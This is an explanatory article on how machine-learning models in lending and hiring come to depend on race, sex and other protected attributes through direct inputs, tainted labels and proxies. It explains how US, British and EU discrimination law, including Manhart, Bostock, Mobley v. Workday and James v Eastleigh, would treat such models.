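# Disparate treatment in machine learning: how models come to decide by race, sex and other protected attributes, and how to test and correct them

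## What disparate treatment means and how a trained model decides

Disparate treatment is the US legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or religion that the law forbids using in certain decisions. Legislators wrote these rules with human decision-makers in mind. Lenders, employers and landlords now let statistical models make part of their decisions, and a model can come to depend on race or sex even if nobody designed it to.

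Two people with the same salary, debts and repayment record apply to a lender for a $200,000 home loan. The lender charges the White applicant 6.5% interest and the Black applicant 7.5%, which is about $2,000 more in the first year. If the rates differ because of race, this is disparate treatment.

Now suppose that the lender ignores race and adds one percentage point to every loan under $60,000. Where Black applicants tend to buy cheaper houses, they will pay the extra point more often. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral rule falls more heavily on one protected group without adequate justification. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, used a similar example in its examination manual until it revised *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025). A lender refused all loans under $60,000 on single-family homes, which shut out a disproportionate number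 of minority applicants. The FDIC added that the disparity alone did not prove a violation, since the lender might have a business reason such as cost.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use a small formula for loan pricing that makes the contrast exact. A clerk who does not discriminate sets the rate

*y* = *β*₀ − *x*₁

where *β*₀ is a fixed base rate and *x*₁ stands for the applicant's relative salary, so that people who earn more pay less. A clerk who discriminates sets

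*y* = *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z*

where *z* encodes race and takes a positive value for White applicants and a negative one for everyone else. With a base rate of 8, a salary term of 1 and *z* at plus or minus 0.5, the discriminating clerk arrives at the 6.5% and 7.5% above. The surcharge on small loans would add a term for the size of the loan and no term for race.

Disparate treatment can involve more than price. In another of the FDIC's examples, a credit card had a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for older ones. In a third, a lender helped a non-minority couple correct an error in their credit report, but rejected a minority couple over their report without discussing it with them. Disparate treatment requires no showing of prejudice, according to *Fair Lending*, a page by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *What Is Disparate-Impact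 Discrimination?* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, nonetheless describes it as intentional harm. The OCC explains that courts regard a difference in treatment as intentional when no credible, nondiscriminatory reason accounts for it.

### The statutes

Three federal statutes cover most of the decisions at issue. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with fifteen or more employees from discriminating in hiring, dismissal, pay or conditions because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination on those grounds, and on grounds of disability or familial status, in home sales, rentals and related transactions such as home loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors from discriminating because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income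 comes from public assistance.

Which attributes are protected depends on the decision being made. Marital status is protected in credit decisions but is not on the list in Title VII, which covers employment. A mortgage lender has to follow the lists of protected attributes for both housing and credit. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) matches disparate treatment to the European term "direct discrimination" and disparate impact to "indirect discrimination".

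US lending law still bans disparate treatment, but disparate impact no longer has equal standing. Title VII expressly provides for disparate-impact claims in employment. For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule on April 22, 2026 stating that the credit act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations are challenging it in court, with written arguments expected to run into January 2027, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The FDIC had already stopped looking for disparate impact, according to *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025), published by the bankers' trade group ICBA.

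### How a model learns from past cases

The kind of model lenders use is a formula, sometimes a very long one, that turns facts about an applicant into a number. Developers obtain the details of the formula through supervised learning rather than writing them by hand. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the goal of supervised learning as predicting a target from the available features.

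A lender's training data might be a table with one row for each of 10,000 past loans. The columns that describe the applicant, such as salary, debts and postcode, are the features. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome or past decision that the developer wants the model to predict. The model estimates risk if the label records whether each borrower repaid, but reproduces the clerks' decisions if the label records the interest rate that a clerk set.

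Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts. For each row, software computes the model's prediction, and a loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the label into a penalty. A common choice is the quadratic loss, (*y* − *ŷ*)², where *y* is the label and *ŷ* the prediction. If the clerk charged 7.5% and the model predicts 7.0%, the loss is 0.25. If the model predicts 6.5%, the error is twice as large and the loss is 1, four times as large. The software averages the loss over all the rows, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this until the average stops falling. The lender can then apply the formula to people who were not in the table.

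A model's output can serve directly as the decision when the lender is setting an interest rate. When the lender is approving or refusing loans, the output is a score, and the lender sets a threshold to turn it into a decision. For example, it might approve everyone whose estimated probability of default is below 0.10. A small dependence on race then changes the decision only for applicants near the threshold. If it adds 0.02 to the score, an applicant at 0.09 is refused, while an applicant at 0.03 is still approved. The FDIC similarly warns that disparate treatment by human lenders is more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, though its reason is that close cases leave the lender more discretion.

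Training is unconstrained when the developer chooses the model only to minimize average loss. A constraint on how the model treats groups might require that approval rates for men and women be nearly equal, or that the output not vary with race. Without such a constraint, training keeps a weight on race if it lowers the average loss, just as it would keep a weight on salary.

### How a formula without motives can depend on race

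People can act on racist or sexist motives. In a guide to discrimination law for machine-learning researchers, the Stanford AI Lab asks why a model, which has no motives, would treat similar people differently.

The lab starts with an extreme case, a bank that predicts its customers' incomes from their sex alone. Suppose the bank has two male customers, who earn $50,000 and $70,000, and two female customers, who earn $40,000 and $60,000. Predicting the overall average of $55,000 for everyone gives an average quadratic loss of 125, with incomes measured in thousands of dollars. Predicting $60,000 for men and $50,000 for women lowers the loss to 100, so unconstrained training produces the formula that depends on sex. The woman who earns $60,000 now has a lower estimate than the man who earns $50,000, and if the bank lends by estimated income, she will get the smaller loan. If the bank had more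 features, such as occupation and hours worked, it would gain less from knowing her sex.

The labels in that example accurately record what people earn. Labels can also be tainted, meaning that they record past decisions influenced by a protected attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that selected applicants in the 1980s with a program based on its earlier admission files. The staff who made those earlier decisions were biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. A British medical journal commented that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

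The loan formula gives the same result. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that with the discriminating clerk's rates as labels, standard training under quadratic loss produces *ŷ* = *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z*, which is the clerk's own rule, including the race term. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) observes that when discriminating and non-discriminating people work on the same hiring team, a developer who trains a model on the team's decisions may not know whether or how discrimination affected them.

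If "because of race" can't refer to motive when applied to a formula, the phrase needs another meaning. Researchers usually change the race input, hold every other input fixed, and check whether the output changes. They call the change in output the direct effect. In the clerk's rule, it is one percentage point. A court might require more evidence before finding disparate treatment, but this comparison at least shows how much the model's output depends directly on race.

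### How the attribute reaches the model

How easy that comparison is to make depends on how race or sex reaches the model. The attribute may be an input, it may be absent but recoverable from other features, or the model may infer it from free text.

When a protected attribute is an input, as with the bank that knows only its customers' sex, the data table has a column for it. A developer can change the entry, rerun the model and see how the output changes. Developers in regulated fields usually try to avoid using protected attributes as inputs. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper from the lending company Upstart, describes building models without them as the typical way to minimize disparate treatment. Computer scientists call this practice fairness through unawareness.

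Removing the protected attribute's column often achieves little, because other columns carry the same information. Such features are called proxies, and Sharma gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose twenty years of loan records contain nothing about skin colour. The bank's model learns that people in postal code F-67075 often default, and it uses the code in its predictions. If most residents of that area share an ethnic origin, the predictions will also correlate with ethnic origin. Lenders rarely have race on record, so they commonly estimate it from surnames and addresses when they check a model for fairness. A model that uses surnames and addresses has the information to make the same estimate.

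Sharma uses the term proxy capacity for how well a protected attribute can be reconstructed from a feature. An average can hide this capacity. If a yes-or-no feature is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few of its members, it reveals very little about most of the group, but a "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a sufficiently complex model can single out that value. The group's size also matters. By Sharma's formula, if a value is 19 times as common among members as among other people, someone who has it is 95% likely to be a member when members are half the population, but about 37% likely when they are 3% of it. Features can also reveal a protected attribute in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender even if no single page visit would.

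Whether a lender may use a criterion depends on more than whether it is a proxy for a protected attribute. The length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but also correlates with age. Lenders use credit scores even though the scores differ between demographic groups. The researchers Barocas and Selbst noted that relevant criteria may "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership".

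A loan clerk who wants to discriminate by race, but receives online applications that don't mention it, can use neighbourhood instead and charge *y* = *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *x*₂, where *x*₂ is positive for wealthy postcodes and negative for others. An honest clerk who had found that neighbourhood predicts repayment might arrive at the same formula. An investigator could ask the two clerks for their reasons, but with a model has only the weight on *x*₂ and the data that produced it. Definitions of disparate treatment therefore differ on whether proxies count. Sharma's includes decisions based on proxies, while *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, reserves the term for decisions intentionally based on a protected characteristic.

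Language models can work from free text, which has no columns. An employer may give one a résumé to rate, or a lender may give one an applicant's letter. Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in a vast amount of writing, so the word that actually follows serves as the label. They then put it through post-training, which is meant to make it helpful and well behaved. The wording of an application can indicate protected attributes. A first name in a résumé, a pronoun in a reference or a season with a women's football team can reveal gender, and a home town or a place of worship may hint at national origin or religion. Nobody entered any of this as a protected attribute, so there is no entry to delete, and removing the name leaves the other hints in place. The comparison that defines the direct effect is also harder to make. A tester can change the applicant's race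 in a table by editing one cell, but in a letter the tester has to decide which words indicate race and which of those also describe the applicant's qualifications.

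## Deciding whether US law would call a model's decision disparate treatment

Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" a protected attribute, and much of the legal dispute about models is over what those two words require. A lawyer examining a hiring or lending model first asks whether it expressly classifies people by a protected attribute. If it does, the employer or lender will usually lose unless a statute makes an exception. If it doesn't, the lawyer looks for evidence that someone chose the model, or one of its features, for a discriminatory reason. Courts developed these tests mostly in employment cases and use largely the same ones for housing and credit.

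### Rules that classify people expressly

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer used accurate statistics to set pension contributions. The department paid retired workers a monthly pension for life. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made women contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary. This reduced women's take-home pay. The department argued that women as a group would get the value of their higher contributions because they would collect their pensions for longer.

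The Supreme Court held that the surcharge violated Title VII. The statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had paid for extra years of pension they would never receive. The Court also rejected the department's defense that the higher cost of women's pensions justified the surcharge.

A mortality table is a simple predictive model with sex as an input, so *Manhart* is directly relevant to developers who want to keep a protected attribute because it improves accuracy. The bank in the Stanford AI Lab's example predicted incomes more accurately by using sex, but an employer that ranked applicants with such a formula could not defend it by citing its accuracy.

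Good motives do not excuse an express classification either. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment even though the company bore women no ill will. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court applied the ban on disparate treatment to a city that discarded a promotion test because of the race of those who had passed.

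The statutes make some exceptions. An employer may select by sex, religion or national origin where the job requires it, but never by race. A lender may use age in a statistically sound credit scoring system if it does not count age against applicants 62 or older.

### Evidence of a discriminatory reason

Adopting a model for a discriminatory reason can be disparate treatment even if the model does not explicitly use a protected attribute. Direct evidence of that reason might be an email in which a manager asks for a feature that will keep out older applicants. Few employers write such emails, so most plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence, which courts usually analyze using the steps in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

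Percy Green was a Black mechanic who protested against McDonnell Douglas's employment practices after the company laid him off. When it advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and the company turned him down, citing his part in an illegal protest. The Supreme Court divided the proof into three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
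2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason and supports it with admissible evidence. It does not have to prove that this was its real reason.
3. The plaintiff proves that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Courts adapt the first step to the facts of the case. If the plaintiff disproves the employer's reason at the third step, a jury may find discrimination but does not have to.

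When a model made the decision, the employer might say at the second step that the applicant's score fell below the cutoff. To show at the third step that this reason is a pretext, the plaintiff would need to know what produced the score, or how the model scored similar applicants of another race. The employer or its software vendor holds that information. Even if the plaintiff gets it, the third step is a poor test for decisions made by models, because a pretext is a false reason that hides a true one, and an employer that sincerely believed in the score has not hidden anything.

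Plaintiffs who challenge a widespread practice can also use statistics to prove intent. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and the Supreme Court accepted figures like these, together with individual accounts, as proof of intentional discrimination. A gap in a model's selection rates could serve as similar evidence, but it is weaker evidence of intent if the employer can attribute the gap to training on past data.

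### Proving that the attribute caused the decision

A plaintiff also has to connect the protected attribute to the outcome. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex, explains the usual test: a court changes one thing at a time and asks whether the outcome would change. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps an otherwise identical woman who is also attracted to men, his sex is a "but-for" cause of the firing. It does not have to be the only cause or even the main one.

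Researchers who measure a direct effect run the same test on a formula. In the discriminating clerk's loan formula, changing the race term changes the rate, so race is a but-for cause of the extra point. The formula that uses neighbourhood instead of race has no race term, so the rate stays the same if the tester changes the applicant's race and keeps the postcode. But the rate may change if the tester assumes that an applicant of another race would have lived elsewhere. *Bostock* does not settle which comparison to make.

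The opinion does rule out a defence that developers might try, that they did not know which protected attribute an applicant had. In its example, an application form has a single box for applicants who are either Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII, even if it takes care never to learn which of the two any applicant is.

A Title VII claim can also succeed without but-for causation. Suppose a hiring model scores applicants out of 100, passes those with at least 70, and takes five points from Black applicants. A Black applicant who would otherwise score 72 gets 67 and fails, so race is a but-for cause. Another who would otherwise score 60 gets 55, and would have failed anyway. Under a 1991 amendment, the second applicant can still win by showing that race was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If the employer then proves that it would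 have rejected the applicant regardless of race, the court can order it to stop using race and to pay legal fees, but can't award damages or order it to hire the applicant.

The second applicant would lose under two other statutes that often appear in the same lawsuits, because both require but-for causation. The Supreme Court held this for the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) and for Section 1981, an 1866 statute against racial discrimination in contracts, in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020).

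### Whether a model can discriminate when nobody intended it

Many legal scholars expect algorithms to escape most disparate treatment claims. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives two reasons: developers are unlikely to design a model to discriminate, and models often do not use protected attributes as inputs. Most scholarship on algorithms and US discrimination law has therefore concentrated on disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. But if the CFPB's 2026 rule survives in court, a lender's model that has picked up a proxy for a protected attribute without anyone noticing might give rise to neither kind of claim under the credit act.

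The Supreme Court has often described disparate treatment as requiring a discriminatory intent or motive. Its best-known account of intent comes from a constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs when more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the preference even though legislators knew it would shut out women. It said that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Someone who never noticed that a model disfavours women could therefore hardly have chosen it for that reason.

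The reply is that "because of" refers to causation, not malice, as the legal scholar Katie Eyer argued in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* (2021). In her view, proof that the outcome would have been different but for a protected attribute should be enough to establish disparate treatment, without further proof of anyone's state of mind. *Manhart* supports this reading, since the Court asked whether the department would have treated a woman differently but for her sex. British and EU law on direct discrimination also do not require intent. On this view, when a model scores two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their race, an employer that acts on the scores has treated them differently because of race, regardless of what it knew.

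*Manhart*, *Johnson Controls* and *Bostock* do not fully support this reply. They show that a plaintiff need not prove malice, but not that an employer can commit disparate treatment without knowing that it distinguishes by race or sex at all. The employers in all three cases knew what they were basing their decisions on. The department in *Manhart* may have meant no harm, but it meant to charge women more for their pensions.

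A purely causal test also needs a limit on which effects of race count. Race can influence where people live, which schools they attend and how much their parents could save. If every path from race to a decision counted, much of what courts now call disparate impact would become disparate treatment, and defendants could no longer offer a business justification. Counting only the direct effect would keep the two categories separate, but it would allow most of the proxies that models learn. The causal reading is therefore most persuasive for models that receive the protected attribute as an input or give a different answer when only a cue such as a first name changes.

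### *Mobley v. Workday*

The pending lawsuit that comes closest to testing these arguments concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software, and that every one rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. His complaint, quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, attributed the software's behaviour to people with "built-in motivations, conscious and unconscious, to discriminate".

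Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a motion to dismiss Mobley's amended complaint on July 12, 2024 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Mobley had claimed intentional discrimination based on race and age, and disparate impact based on race, age and disability.

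Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Mobley had, however, plausibly alleged that he was qualified and that the software could detect his race and age, since his applications mentioned Morehouse and his graduation in 1995. He also argued that Workday knew of its tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin followed appeals court decisions that awareness of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough. One of them, issued less than three weeks earlier, went against a driver who sued Uber. Mobley may ask to restore the intentional discrimination claims if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, reveals discriminatory intent.

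The ruling is in tension with the causal reading of "because of", since Lin accepted that the software could detect race but still looked for intent on the company's part. However, she did not discuss *Bostock*, and she cited *Manhart* only on whether employers can escape responsibility by delegating decisions. Other judges are free to disagree with her, because this was a trial court's decision on the wording of a complaint.

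The disparate impact claims survived. Lin found that more than 100 rejections across many industries, together with the allegations of biased training data, made it plausible that the tools disproportionately rejected people for reasons such as race, age or disability. Workday had argued that the statutes do not cover software vendors, but Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in the decision.

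Later rulings have mostly concerned who may sue and under which statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty and over that they could join the age claim, which rests on disparate impact alone. One tool at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

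In March 2026, according to Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age act. She also dismissed the plaintiffs' California claims and one woman's disability claim, but let them try again. They did, and on June 22, 2026 Lin ruled on the new version. The defence lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four results:

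- The claims under California's employment discrimination statute may proceed, including those of people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.
- The disability claim may proceed on the theory that hiring tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave.
- A new claim of disparate impact on an Asian American plaintiff is out, because she had not asked permission to add it.
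- So is a new theory that Workday is liable because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff.

None of the four restored the intentional claims that Lin had dismissed in 2024. The disability claim does refer to proxies, but as evidence of how a tool could screen out people who are ill. Workday told the trade publication HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That would answer a charge that the tools use race as an input, but not the charge that they use qualifications that also serve as proxies for protected traits.

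On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of those people. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

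### Applying the tests to four models

**A hiring model takes race as an input.** If the model gives race any weight, it expressly classifies people by race, and its accuracy is irrelevant under *Manhart*. This holds even if training set the weight rather than a person, because the employer supplied the race data and chose to use the resulting model, much as the employer in *Manhart* chose to use mortality tables for its pension plan.

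Recent enforcement has produced settlements instead of rulings on this point. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, analysed 15 legal actions over algorithms. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, accused the tutoring company iTutor of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC, one applicant got an interview by resubmitting the same application with a later birth date. In another, the Justice Department accused Meta of targeting housing advertisements by race and sex. In 2022 Meta agreed to stop targeting them by such characteristics and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. Because both companies settled, no court decided in either case how to treat a weight that a model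 had learned by itself.

**An employer picks a proxy to exclude a group.** This too is disparate treatment, but it is hard to prove why the employer picked the proxy. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that firing him to avoid the pension was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different, even if they tend to go together. It left open whether an employer discriminates by age when it targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old.

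Lin's 2024 order has an example closer to software. At the hearing, she asked Workday about a vendor that knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin reasoned in the order that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent. The case was hypothetical, but she plainly regarded the vendor's conduct as intentional discrimination.

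**A model learns a proxy and nobody notices.** Under *Hazen Paper* and the ruling in *Mobley*, a plaintiff would probably lose a disparate treatment claim and have to rely on disparate impact. There may be an exception for very close proxies. In a footnote to *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), a federal appeals court said that some neutral criteria are so closely tied to a group that using them amounts to express discrimination. Its example was gray hair as a proxy for age. A model that marks down applicants for playing in a women's football team might qualify, but one that marks down a racially mixed postcode would not. Chien and colleagues likewise give algorithms that treat groups differently based on proxies as an example of disparate treatment. Scholars still debate whether the exception covers a proxy that no person selected.

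**A company keeps using a vendor's tool after learning that it discriminates.** Whether this is disparate treatment may depend on what the company learned. If its tests show only that fewer Black applicants pass, knowing about that gap does not amount to intent under *Feeney* and the decisions that Lin followed, although the company would be exposed to a disparate impact claim. If the tests show that the tool gives the same résumé a lower score when the applicant is Black, the company knows that race itself changes the decision. A plaintiff could then argue that by keeping the tool, the company has knowingly adopted a racial rule. That argument is stronger than the one Mobley lost, but it is untested. The legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein went further in *Reckless Discrimination* (2017), arguing that an employer should be liable for disparate treatment if it recklessly disregards the risk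 of bias in its decisions.

A plaintiff may find it hard to prove what a company knew. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the *Mobley* case refused to make Workday hand over data from its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge held the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The plaintiffs must therefore find elsewhere the evidence of intent that would let Mobley ask the court to reinstate the dismissed claims.

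## Deciding whether British or EU law would call it direct discrimination

A claimant in Britain or the EU does not need evidence of intent, which Derek Mobley lacks. Under the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, an employer or lender discriminates directly if, because of a protected attribute, it treats someone less favourably than it treats or would treat others. The EU's equality directives use much the same test, but say "on grounds of" instead of "because of". A woman rejected by a hiring model can compare her score with the one it would have given a man with her qualifications, so she need not find a man it accepted. British law developed alongside EU law while the United Kingdom was a member, and the two are still broadly the same, as Sargeant and Magnusson point out in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

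Good motives don't excuse direct discrimination. Lady Hale wrote in the *JFS* case (2009) that "the law admits of no defence". A Jewish school in London gave priority to children whom Orthodox religious law recognised as Jewish, which usually depended on the mother's descent. A majority of the UK Supreme Court, including Lady Hale, held that this was direct race discrimination, even though the school was acting on sincere religious belief.

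A defendant can justify indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

### Why the classification often decides the case

In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) imagines an employer that knows its managers underrate women. It replaces their assessments with software that also gives women lower scores on average, but by a smaller margin. A woman who misses a promotion then sues.

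If the court treats this as indirect discrimination, the employer can argue that it wanted objective assessments, that the software is at least as accurate as the managers, and that it chose the least biased option available. Kelly-Lyth thinks this defence would probably succeed if the court accepted the software as a suitable way to assess staff. The claimant could dispute its suitability, because software that accurately predicts whom biased managers will promote has only learned their bias. If the court finds direct discrimination, it will not consider the employer's justification.

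As an exception, an employer can require a protected attribute that the job really demands. Both systems also allow more room to justify differences based on age, and British lenders and insurers may use age to price risk. A credit model with age as an input is therefore legally much safer than one with sex as an input.

EU law also used to let insurers charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics supported the difference. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down this exception with effect from December 2012. The Court held that using sex to set premiums was incompatible with equal treatment, even though sex helps predict claims. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result on pensions in *Manhart*.

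*Test-Achats* concerned sex as an explicit input. An insurer that deletes the sex column may still have data on who works part-time, and a model could use that to recover some of the deleted information. Whether this is direct discrimination depends on how closely the substitute tracks the protected attribute.

### Criteria that cannot be separated from a protected attribute

In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council. The council gave free entry to anyone who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. She swam for free and he paid 75p. The rule did not mention sex, and the council's purpose was to help pensioners.

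The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) that this was direct discrimination. According to XpertHR's *Gender-based criteria are directly discriminatory*, the question was whether James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and he did not have to prove that his sex was the council's reason.

British judges have since used the case to explain when a criterion counts as a stand-in for a protected attribute. They look for "exact correspondence", which means everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In this case, only men lost out from the difference in pension ages, and it did not matter that men over 65 swam for free.

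The Court of Justice asks whether the criterion is "inextricably linked" to the attribute, and its answers are harder to predict.

| Case | Criterion | Attribute | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *Maruko* (2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | Possibly, for the national court to decide |
| *Hay* (2013) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
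| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
| *Bedi* (2018) | Entitlement to an early retirement pension | Disability | No |
| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing any visible sign of belief at work | Religion or belief | No |
| *Müller* (2021) | Wearing large, conspicuous signs of belief at work | Religion or belief | Possibly, for the national court to decide |

In *Hay*, a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married, but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Heterosexual couples in civil partnerships lost out too, so the criterion did not correspond exactly to sexual orientation. The Court still found direct discrimination because same-sex couples could not qualify. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, concludes from such rulings that the Court does not insist on 100% correspondence, but also finds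 them somewhat inconsistent. In *Bedi*, by contrast, the Court counted it against the claimant that the criterion also covered people without disabilities.

*Jyske Finans* is the closest of these cases to credit scoring. A Danish lender asked a customer for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed he was born outside the EU and its associated countries. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself reveal ethnic origin, since people of many ethnic origins are born in any one country. On that reasoning, a postcode would rarely be inextricably linked to ethnic origin either.

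### The argument that learned models can discriminate directly

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argued that some common forms of algorithmic bias could be direct discrimination. Until then, European scholars had mostly treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth's later article sets out two ways algorithmic bia​s could be direct discrimination.

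One way a decision can be direct discrimination is through its criterion. If a model gives applicants a lower score for having attended a girls' school, the employer that uses it discriminates directly, even if the model learned that criterion in training and nobody chose it.

The other route to direct discrimination is through the reasons behind the decision. British courts find it when a protected attribute influenced a manager, even unconsciously, and even if the manager relied on something that only loosely tracks the attribute. Suppose managers preferred men for years, and a model trained on their choices learned to prefer the traits of the people they hired. Kelly-Lyth and two co-authors regard this as the automated equivalent of implicit bias and argue that the law must treat it the same way.

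If a British court learned that the loan clerk had used neighbourhood as a substitute for race, it would find direct discrimination, however many White applicants also lived in the poorer areas. A model trained on the clerk's rates could charge each applicant the same rate the clerk did. If the model's use of neighbourhood counted only as indirect discrimination, the lender could gain a defence by automating the clerk's job.

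Some biased systems fit neither description. A facial recognition system trained mostly on photographs of white men may fail to recognise a Black woman when she tries to log in to work. The system may have had no biased decisions to copy and may use no criterion that stands in for race. Kelly-Lyth still thinks it "artificial to deny" that the woman is at a disadvantage on grounds of race and sex.

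### Two tests for a proxy

In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) turn the case law on inseparable criteria into two questions that a developer can investigate. The first, proxy capacity, is whether a feature or combination of features in the data is inextricably linked to a protected attribute. The second, proxy use, is whether that feature or combination affects the model's output in a way that leaves someone worse off. A claim of this kind of direct discrimination requires both.

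Weerts and colleagues illustrate capacity with a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models that predict income. One column records each person's relationship to the householder. Of the people listed as "husband", 19,715 are men and one is a woman. Of those listed as "wife", 2,328 are women and three are men. These two entries have capacity even though the column as a whole scores only 0.271 on a measure of association with sex that runs from 0 to 1. The score is low because other entries, such as "own child", are poor predictors of sex.

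Suppose a lender trains an income model on these data. If the model lowers its estimate for anyone listed as "wife", and the lender then offers her a smaller loan, the relationship column passes both tests. But the model might put no weight on that column because occupation and hours worked provide enough information. The column would then pass the capacity test but fail the use test, so it could not support a claim.

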